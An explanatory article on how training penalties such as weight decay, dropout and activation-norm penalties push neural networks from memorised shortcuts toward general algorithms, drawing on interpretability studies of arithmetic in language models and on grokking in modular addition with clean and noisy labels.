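# Penalising shortcut solutions during training so that language models learn general algorithms

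## What shortcuts, general algorithms and training penalties are

A shortcut is a solution that scores well on data like the training data but relies on memorised answers or surface cues that fail elsewhere. A general algorithm is a computation that gives the right answer on every valid input, including kinds absent from training. Both can fit the same training data. A training penalty is a term added to the training objective, or another change to the training signal, that makes one kind of solution score worse than the other.

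### Why several solutions fit the same data

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) in a text. Its usual loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.020 when p is 98% and zero when p is 100%.

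This loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so two networks that agree on those examples have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis (2020) illustrated this in *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient about image classifiers. They trained a three-layer network on pictures in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two, so position and shape fitted the training pictures equally well. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly but failed when the shapes changed corners, because it had sorted the pictures by position. The article also describes a pneumonia classifier that identified the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray and used that hospital's pneumonia rate, which helped little on scans from other hospitals.

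Addition shows the range of possible solutions more exactly. Suppose a network is trained on sums drawn from the 10,000 possible pairs of whole numbers below 100. It could store each answer separately, such as 85 for 47 + 38 and 86 for 47 + 39. A circuit is the part of a network's weights and activations (its intermediate values) that carries out one identifiable computation, and a circuit that stores answers this way is a memorising circuit. It cannot answer pairs that were not in the training examples, so an ordinary test on unseen pairs exposes it.

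A network could also combine rough heuristics. One rule uses the fact that the operands are near 50 and 40 to place the answer roughly in the eighties. Another uses the last digits, 7 and 8, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 85. These rules work on unseen pairs below 100, so an ordinary test does not expose them, but they don't help with 4,738 + 3,812.

The school method carries digits. Let aₖ and bₖ be the digits in column k, counted from the right, and cₖ the carry into that column, with c₀ = 0. Then

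sₖ = (aₖ + bₖ + cₖ) mod 10, and cₖ₊₁ = ⌊(aₖ + bₖ + cₖ) / 10⌋,

where sₖ is the digit to write down and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 47 + 38 the units give 15, so 5 with a carry of 1, and the tens give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The same two formulas serve numbers of any length, which makes this a general algorithm.

### How large language models do arithmetic

For some years it was unclear which of these solutions large language models learn from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights and found something between memorisation and an algorithm. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token as the answer. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activation with its value from a different problem, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. They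 used this technique, called activation patching, to trace the answers to neurons (simple units, thousands to a layer) in the middle and late layers. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers.

Most of these neurons responded to a narrow numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the tokens in that range. Others depended on whether an operand was even, or on its size. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to such a pattern. The model answers 158 because many neurons each raise thatAnswer's score slightly, a mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics". The developers of one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, had published copies saved during training, and the heuristics already explained most of the accuracy of the earliest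 copy that did arithmetic well. Nikankin and colleagues left open whether regularisation, the usual name for training penalties, would lead a model to learn anything better.

Later studies found more order in how models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models of 6 to 8 billion weights. In their account, a model represents each number as a point on a generalised helix, where one coordinate grows with the number and others go round circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model then adds by rotation, like moving a clock hand forward, perhaps through identities such as cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They could not isolate the step that does this, and they say the same model may also use other methods. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as divided into two camps,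 one with evidence for algorithms and the other for heuristics.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in models of 7 to 70 billion weights. When they copied the units group's activations from a run of 261 + 512 = 773 into a run of 347 + 231 = 578, the output became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such interventions produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, uses one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to compute its last digit.

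Baeumel and colleagues left carries, where the mechanisms are weakest, out of their main experiments. Language models write a sum from left to right, so they need each carry before they have worked out the columns that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that three models estimate the carry from the next column alone. In 147 + 253, the tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which suggests no carry into the hundreds, but the carry from the units raises it to 10 and the answer is 400.

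Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe a related weakness in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential"

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where rⱼ is the sum of the digits in the column j places to the right. The true carry is Φ rounded down: column sums of 14 and 11 give 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, hence a carry of 1. The model's activations vary smoothly with Φ. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of it, so that a value just below a whole number sometimes ends up above it and the written digit is wrong by one. A procedure that carried whole digits would have no such borderline cases.

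These heuristics can work across different types of prompt. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights use a shared core of heuristic neurons for symbols, word problems and Python code. Where a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the shared activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14, with neurons that it also uses for plain sums. The mechanism is therefore general across wordings, though whether it is general across numbers is a separate question.

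The language models of 2024 and 2025 did not reliably apply a general algorithm for addition to long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew in every model that answered without running code. Shifted columns and wrong carries at column sums of 9 or 10 accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemini Pro model followed no regular curve as the numbers got longer, possibly because the model used different methods at different lengths. The errors did follow a regular curve when the prompt told the model to use one explicit digit-by-digit procedure.

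The architecture does not rule out a proper carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer (the type of network behind these language models) that was trained on multiplication with an empty position before each digit of the answer. This network built an explicit representation of the carry. According to the paper, large models differ because their training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry. If so, the solution a model learns depends on how it is trained, and a penalty is one way to change that training.

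### The penalised objective

With a penalty, training lowers the sum

total loss = task loss + λR.

The task loss measures errors on the training examples. R measures a property of the network, such as the sum of its squared weights, and the penalty strength λ sets how much that property counts. Weight decay, the most common penalty, shrinks all weights towards zero at each training step. Much of the research on grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data, involves weight decay.

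In an invented example, the general algorithm has a task loss of 0.020 and R = 3, and the shortcut has a task loss of 0.018 and R = 5. Without a penalty, the shortcut has a slightly lower loss. With a penalty, the totals are 0.020 + 3λ for the algorithm and 0.018 + 5λ for the shortcut. The algorithm has the lower total when 0.002 < 2λ, that is, when λ exceeds 0.001.

| λ | Total loss, algorithm | Total loss, shortcut | Lower total |
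|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0180 | shortcut |
| 0.0005 | 0.0215 | 0.0205 | shortcut |
| 0.001 | 0.0230 | 0.0230 | equal |
| 0.002 | 0.0260 | 0.0280 | algorithm |

In general, the threshold is the algorithm's extra task loss relative to the shortcut, divided by the amount by which its R is lower. λ also has an upper limit, because a network that ignores its input might have R = 0 and a task loss of 0.700. Once λ passes 0.680 / 3, or about 0.227, that useless solution has the lowest total of the three.

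Now suppose the shortcut has R = 1 instead of 5. Its total is 0.018 + λ, and the algorithm's total is higher by 0.002 + 2λ. A positive λ widens this gap, so λ must be negative for training to favour the algorithm. With λ = −0.002, for example, the algorithm's total is 0.014 and the shortcut's is 0.016. A negative λ in effect rewards a high R. Before choosing λ, one therefore has to know which solution has the higher R, and for a real task this is often the hard part.

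This arithmetic shows which solution has the lower total loss, penalty included, but training may never get from one solution to the other through small steps that each lower that loss.

### Errors in the data and simplicity bias

Errors in the training data are one reason a shortcut can have the lower task loss. Label noise means errors in the answers, such as a training example that gives 17 + 25 = 43. Input noise, which some papers call feature noise, means errors in the inputs but not in the answers. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 might appear in the training set as 17 + 26 = 42.

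A single faulty example looks much the same whether the error is in the label or the input, but the two kinds of error have different effects across the whole data set. Under label noise, a network that memorises the wrong answers has a lower training loss than one that adds correctly, and the penalty has to outweigh that difference. Under input noise, the visible input no longer determines which problem produced the answer. The best available prediction is then an average over the inputs that could have been the original, and this average can be a smoother and simpler function than the true rule. In that case, a penalty on complexity would push the network further from the true rule.

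Even without a penalty, a trained network tends to settle on simpler functions among those that fit the data about equally well. This tendency is called simplicity bias. The article in The Gradient makes the stronger claim that networks always learn the easiest solution, and adds that what counts as easy depends on the combination of architecture, data, loss and optimisation method. The bias could help with clean addition, since the carrying rule has a far shorter description than a table of 10,000 answers. It hurt in the stars and moons example, because the position of a shape is easier to pick up than its outline. There is also no single measure of simplicity. Small weights, a short description and low sensitivity to changes in the input are different properties, and a solution can be simple by one measure and complex by another.

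### Three tests of whether a network learned the algorithm

Researchers cannot tell from a low total loss whether a network has learned a shortcut or a general algorithm, so they test its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, inspect its circuit, or remove parts of the network.

An out-of-distribution test uses inputs drawn differently from the training data, such as stars in the moons' corners or hundred-digit sums, chosen so that the shortcut and the algorithm give different answers. Passing is weak evidence that a model has learned the algorithm if another shortcut also works on the new inputs, or if the answer comes from somewhere else. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better than the other models on long numbers because it usually ran a short Python script. A failure can also mislead. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026)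 points out that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing a longer numeral and applying the addition procedure to it. A network could have learned the procedure but fail to represent the longer numeral.

Inspection means searching the weights and activations for the quantities that the algorithm needs, such as the carry. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one quantity from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use that quantity correctly. *Rethinking Evaluation* reports probe accuracies of up to 99.8% for remainders in base 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, but accuracy on whole sums still collapsed once the numbers had more digits. Feucht and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. For questions about months that the model got wrong, the correct intermediate sum was present in 63% of their interventions. Inspection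 also depends on what the researcher thinks to look for. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of heuristic by human judgement, and some important neurons fitted none of them.

Removal, or ablation, sets chosen activations to zero or to their average and measures the damage. Feucht and colleagues silenced 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%; when they silenced all the other neurons of that layer instead, it fell only to 86%. Nikankin and colleagues expressed such results as the faithfulness of a circuit C,

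F(C) = (N(C) − N(∅)) / (N(M) − N(∅)),

where N is the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring answer, measured with only the circuit intact (C), with nothing intact (∅) and with the whole model intact (M). A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model.

This test can understate a part's importance when other parts do the same job. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of only 29 points from 95%, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The test also covers only the problems researchers run it on, and both Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues searched for circuits using only problems that the model already solved. High faithfulness on such problems does not distinguish an algorithm from a shortcut, since the arithmetic circuit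 in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 but was a bag of heuristics.

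## Modular addition with correct labels: weight decay

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock. For whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, written a + b mod p. With p = 113, for instance, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are only p² possible inputs, or 12,769 for p = 113, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. They can therefore check that a network is right on every valid input for that p, which is impossible for ordinary addition. The networks in these experiments are small, mostly with fewer than a million weights, and every training label is correct.

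### The first report of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn that 5 lies between 4 and 6 only from the examples. Their main example was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half improved little until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near one million. They named this late jump grokking.

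Power and colleagues left weight decay out of that run to show how late the jump could come. When they compared training methods on another table, the products of permutations of five objects, weight decay helped most. Networks trained with it needed less than half as many examples to generalise within 100,000 steps as networks trained with most other methods. Smaller training sets also lengthened the delay. When the training set was 25 to 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%.

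### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it has generalised. They trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 225,000 weights on 30% of the table for p = 113, with weight decay of λ = 1. With their learning rate of 0.001, this shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. The network soon fitted the training pairs but took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalise.

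The trained network treats numbers as angles and adds by rotation, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for large language models. It does this in three steps:

1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, it converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
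3. It gives each candidate answer c a logit, a score that the network then converts into a probability. The logit is approximately a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the chosen frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network therefore needs no separate step to reduce a + b modulo p.

For example, 5 + 4 mod 7 is 2. For k = 1, w is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The angle for 5 is 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the angle for 4 is 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. These correspond to 102.9°, the position of 2 on the circle. The scores for all seven candidates, with frequencies 1 and 2, are as follows.

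| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, and with two it scores 1.60 higher. Using several frequencies matters more when p is large. For p = 113, a single frequency would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

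To check this account, they examined the activations that feed the output and found the cosine and sine of the summed angle for each of the five frequencies. These terms explained over 90% of the variation in the directions they examined. Deleting every other frequency from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was slightly harmful noise. When they instead deleted the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm with other frequencies.

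### How the circuit grew before test accuracy rose

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they used two losses to measure its growth during training. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits and measures how well the trigonometric circuit performs alone. Excluded loss removes those five frequencies and measures the error on the training pairs. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five should barely change the loss of a network that memorises but should greatly increase the loss of one that relies on the algorithm.

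For the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together, as expected if the network was memorising. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually switching from memory to the algorithm to answer the training pairs. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply and test loss fell suddenly. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup, because weight decay was removing the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm on unseen pairs.

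The sudden jump in accuracy was therefore the end of a gradual process. However, computing the two measures requires knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a jump would happen.

### Why weight decay can favour the algorithm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training would replace a memorising circuit that already gives perfect training answers. The usual loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by making the logits larger. With p = 113, the loss is about 0.005 if the correct logit leads all the others by 10, and about 0.0000002 if it leads by 20. Larger logits normally require larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logit with smaller weights, and the balance between lowering the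 loss and weight decay leaves the more efficient circuit stronger.

A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the number of training examples grows, because it has to store each new example and its weights must grow to keep the logits at the same level. The algorithm already answers the new example correctly, so it doesn't need to change. Suppose that memorising adds 0.03 units to the weight penalty R per example, while the algorithm adds 30 units in total. The two penalties are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. With 500 examples, memorising has the smaller penalty, at 15 units, but with 3,830 examples, about 30% of the table, its penalty rises to 115 units.

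Both circuits in this case have the same task loss, so for any positive weight decay strength λ, the circuit with the smaller weight penalty has the lower total loss. Changing λ should therefore not affect the critical dataset size.

For a delay to occur, the algorithm must be not only more efficient than memorising but also slower to learn, so that memorising comes first. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two hand-built lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training inputs. Training could adjust the strength of each table. Test loss fell late when the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to learn. It fell at once when both tables were equally quick to learn, and never fell when the fully correct table was less efficient.

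### Networks that revert or stop halfway

Varma and colleagues then tested the theory on one-layer transformers with p = 113. To measure how large the weights must be for pure memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit. Networks that used almost only the trigonometric algorithm needed weights of the same size however large the training set was, as predicted. In both groups, the size of the weights needed varied a good deal with the random starting weights.

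A stronger test started with networks that had already learned the algorithm. Varma and colleagues trained them on the full table to 100% accuracy, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The fall was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost the same. Networks usually forget because they are trained on new examples, but here the only change was that old examples were removed.

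The theory also allows a mixture of the two circuits near the critical size. To look for one, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starting weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six ended with a clear late jump to partial accuracy, one of them levelling off at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. The researchers guess that many of the partial cases would also have generalised fully with longer training, and the network at 83% may be one of them.

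The critical size is also less definite than in the theory. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that started from the algorithm kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the starting point affects which circuit the network learns.

### The strength of weight decay and the length of the delay

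Stronger weight decay shortens the delay, within limits. Nanda and colleagues report this for λ from 0.3 to 3, but the epoch counts they give increase with λ: about 3,000 for λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for λ = 1 and 20,000 for λ = 3. The first and last figures appear to be swapped.

One experiment by Nanda and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a critical dataset size that does not depend on λ. With p = 53 and about 840 training pairs, networks never generalised at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. They suggest that small weights are enough to memorise so few examples, and that networks therefore need stronger decay to learn the general algorithm. The result is also consistent with the account of Varma and colleagues, in which λ should affect only how quickly networks generalise, if the runs at λ = 1 ended too early.

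Too much weight decay stops networks from learning. In *NeuralGrok*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several modular tasks with p = 97. A weight decay of 0.001 worked, but at 0.01 the networks neither memorised the training pairs nor generalised. Nanda and colleagues succeeded with a value a hundred times larger than 0.01, so a good λ in one set-up is a poor guide to a good λ in another.

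Even with weight decay of 0.001, the networks' test accuracy swung between nearly 100% and less than 5% after they had generalised. Rescaling every gradient (the direction and size of a training step) to a constant length largely removed the swings. It also let a network learn a harder task, ac + bd − e mod 7, which networks trained in the ordinary way with weight decay had failed to learn within a million steps. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining this rescaling with a little weight decay. Their own method, in which a second small network learns to adjust the gradients, cut the steps needed to learn addition from 1,650 to 900.

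### A penalty on the size of activations

Weight decay limits large logits indirectly. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, propose a penalty on the activations that lead to them. If h is the list of d activations in a layer and ‖h‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of their squares), the penalty is

R = (‖h‖ − √d)² / d.

For a layer of 512 units, the target length √d is about 22.6. R is 0 at that length, 1 at twice that and 81 at ten times that. The idea is that a network can lower its training loss by lengthening h without changing its direction, which makes existing answers more confident but adds no new structure. The penalty discourages this lengthening and leaves the direction free to change.

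The main experiment used a plain two-layer network trained on half of the addition table for p = 97, with five random starts per method. Dropout, which is included in the comparison below, randomly switches off units during training.

| Method | Epochs to 90% test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.001 | not reached in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 15,540 | 100% |
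| Dropout | 22,000 | 98.5% |
| Penalty pulling activations towards zero | 15,000 | 100% |
| Activation-norm penalty, λ = 0.05 | 2,460 | 100% |

The new penalty was about six times faster than the stronger weight decay. Every penalty strength tried, from 0.001 to 1, led to full accuracy, with onset between 2,460 and 9,900 epochs. The speedup was smaller in a small transformer, from 8,000 epochs to 5,200.

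The sixfold figure may overstate the penalty's advantage. In a second comparison, apparently with the same set-up, Tiwari and colleagues report an onset of 6,167 epochs for their penalty, which would make it only 2.5 times faster than weight decay of 0.1. In that comparison, a network with layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales the activations for each input, reached the threshold in 8,000 epochs without any new penalty. The "strong" weight decay is a tenth of the value used in the earlier transformer experiments, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap further. Tiwari and colleagues also say that their penalty changes several properties of the network at once, and that they cannot tell which of these causes the speed-up.

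The largest model in the study was a transformer with 10 million weights, trained on ordinary three-digit addition with the digits of the answer reversed. The penalty reduced the training steps needed to reach 90% test accuracy from an average of 22,500 to 9,800 over three runs, though each step took about 9% longer. The test sums were a random fifth of the data and had the same length as the training sums. A network could pass such a test with heuristics like those in large language models, so the result shows that the model generalised faster to unseen three-digit sums, but not whether it learned to carry. On a small language-modelling task, predicting the next character of Shakespeare, the penalty did not speed up training and made predictions slightly worse.

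*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a stricter version of the idea, in which the architecture bounds the size of the internal representations. A network whose representations cannot grow freely is expected to skip the long memorising phase.

### Grokking without weight decay

The first reported case of grokking occurred without weight decay, so weight decay is not always necessary. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They speculate that gradient descent (training by small steps that lower the loss) has an effect similar to that of weight decay, but weaker. However, Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay (λ = 0). Excluded loss did not rise in those runs, which suggests that the trigonometric circuit never formed.

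In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace such failures to rounding errors. Once a network answers every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant lowers the loss without changing any answer. They found that most of each update goes in this direction, so the logits keep growing. To turn the logits into probabilities, the computer adds up e^z for each answer's logit z. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1, so when the wrong answers' logits are about 16 or more below the correct one, their terms can disappear from the sum. The computed loss is then zero, the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient, and learning stops.

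Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing e^z with a function that grows far more slowly, equal to z + 1 for positive z and 1/(1 − z) for negative z. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the table for p = 113, without weight decay. The network had stayed at chance on the test pairs with the standard function, but it grokked with the new one. Its weights grew substantially as it grokked, so a network can reach the general solution without the shrinking weights seen in earlier experiments. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scales the logits, and the network generalised quickly, without a long memorising phase first.

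These results weaken one argument for weight decay. A network that fails at λ = 0 may be stuck because of floating-point arithmetic, and weight decay may help partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue. The efficiency theory can still explain the ungrokking experiments, which all used weight decay and whose networks kept changing.

### Whether the memorising phase is an artefact

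A more practical objection is that grokking arises from an awkward set-up, and that ordinary good practice would give generalisation without a memorising phase. Much of the evidence about the delay supports this. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on at least 60% of the table for p = 113 generalised immediately. With p = 401 and 30% of the table, networks generalised immediately at every weight decay from 0.3 to 8. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay by changing only the inputs. They gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own input unit, which made the examples harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together without any penalty.

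In these experiments, weight decay did not make up for a severe shortage of training data. For p = 113, networks trained on 10% or 20% of the addition table failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs at λ = 1. For p = 401, networks trained on 5% or 10% of the table also failed to generalise at λ = 1.

### Faster learning or a different final solution

The gains from penalties on this task are mostly in speed. With half the table, the activation-norm penalty and the stronger weight decay both reached 100% accuracy and differed only in how long they took. With 30% of the table for p = 97, the penalty took 26,980 epochs, while the weight decay had not succeeded when training stopped at 50,000 but might have done so later. The finding by Power and colleagues that weight decay halves the data needed is open to the same doubt, because each of their runs was limited to 100,000 steps.

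Ungrokking is better evidence that a penalty can affect the final solution. The networks already answered the small training set correctly, so training errors don't explain why they lost the algorithm. The penalty on its weights is a plausible cause, and in this case it moved the networks to the shortcut. Varma and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in these runs, but a comparison with no weight decay would be a more direct test.

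Penalties also change the form of the algorithm. Tiwari and colleagues found that weight decay of 0.1 concentrated the computation in two or three frequencies, whereas their penalty produced a cluster of about ten neurons for each of the 48 possible frequencies. Both networks answered every test pair correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that dropout left the frequencies less sharply defined in their networks. The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that plain one-layer networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and that one-layer transformers use far fewer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a model that receives the numbers as pictures and generates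 a picture of the answer. It describes periodic features that combine through the same trigonometric identities.

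## Modular addition with wrong labels: weight decay and dropout

With wrong labels, memorising lowers the training loss below what correct addition can reach, so the strength of the penalty starts to matter.

### A table with a third of its training answers replaced

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, studied this case with addition modulo 97. They trained on half of the 97² = 9,409 possible pairs, about 4,700. In their main example, they replaced the labels of 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, with random numbers from 0 to 96. About 17 of these would be correct by chance, which leaves roughly 1,630 wrong labels and 3,070 correct ones. The test labels were all correct.

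Their network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and about 145,000 weights. It gave each of the 97 candidate answers a score, and the loss was the squared distance between these scores and their targets, which were 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the others. With their learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of λ = 15 shrank every weight by 15% at each step, compared with 0.1% in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues.

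Without a penalty, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both training and test pairs, so it had both learned the rule and memorised the wrong labels. With λ = 15, it gave the correct sum even for the training pairs with wrong labels. Its training accuracy therefore settled near 65%, the share of correct labels, while its test accuracy was 100%. Doshi and colleagues call this "inversion", because test accuracy is normally lower than training accuracy. With λ = 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it, as its weights kept shrinking towards zero.

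| Phase | Where it occurs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | λ = 0 | near 100% | near 100% |
| Partial inversion | λ = 5 | 70% to 90% | near 100% |
| Full inversion | λ = 15, or suitable dropout | about 65% | 100% |
| Forgetting | λ = 20 | falls to chance | falls to chance |
| Confusion | very high dropout | below 90% | below 90% |
| Memorisation | too few examples or too many errors | near 100% | chance |

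The scores for individual pairs show the two solutions competing. For a training pair with a wrong label, the network's scores peak at both the wrong label and the true sum. Compared with the peak at the true sum, the peak at the wrong label is higher at λ = 0, similar at λ = 5, and much lower at λ = 15.

Doshi and colleagues saw forgetting only with adaptive optimisers, which scale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a phase also called forgetting with plain gradient descent, on correctly labelled addition modulo 23. Its example of forgetting uses about ten times as much weight decay as its example of grokking. But its definition is looser, because it requires only that training accuracy pass 90% and later drop below that level, whether or not the network ever learned the rule.

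### Separating periodic from memorising neurons

In the trigonometric algorithm, a neuron's weights rise and fall periodically as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Weights that store arbitrary answers have no such pattern. Doshi and colleagues measured the difference with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a quantity from physics. A Fourier transform first splits a list of weights into components of different frequencies. If s_f is the share of the total squared size that belongs to component f, then

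IPR = Σ s_f².

A list with everything in one component has an IPR of 1. If four components have equal shares, the IPR is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, and if all 97 do, it is 1/97, or about 0.01. A neuron's IPR is the average for its three lists of weights: those from the first number, those from the second and those to the answers.

In the network trained without a penalty, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low IPR. Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-IPR neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels dropped steadily, while accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest-IPR neurons, test accuracy dropped, but the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. Together, these results are good evidence that this network used different neurons to memorise the wrong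 labels and to do modular addition.

The separation was imperfect because the low-IPR neurons also cancelled small unwanted terms in the output of the periodic ones. Deleting the low-IPR neurons therefore affected the test loss irregularly, even where accuracy did not change.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found memorisation and generalisation much more entangled in a similar network trained on addition modulo 113, with a different activation function and the usual cross-entropy loss. Deleting whole neurons improved test accuracy only modestly. Keeping every neuron but only the strongest frequency in each one's weights worked much better. With 80% of the training labels wrong, this filter raised test accuracy to nearly 100%. The network had therefore learned the rule from about 1,280 correct labels among 6,380, although its unfiltered output didn't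 show this. The filter requires knowing in advance that the rule is periodic, which limits its use on other tasks.

### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation

As Doshi and colleagues increased weight decay or dropout, the number of low-IPR (memorising) neurons fell and the number of high-IPR (periodic) neurons rose. At full inversion, almost no memorising neurons remained, and deleting the periodic neurons brought back few of the wrong answers.

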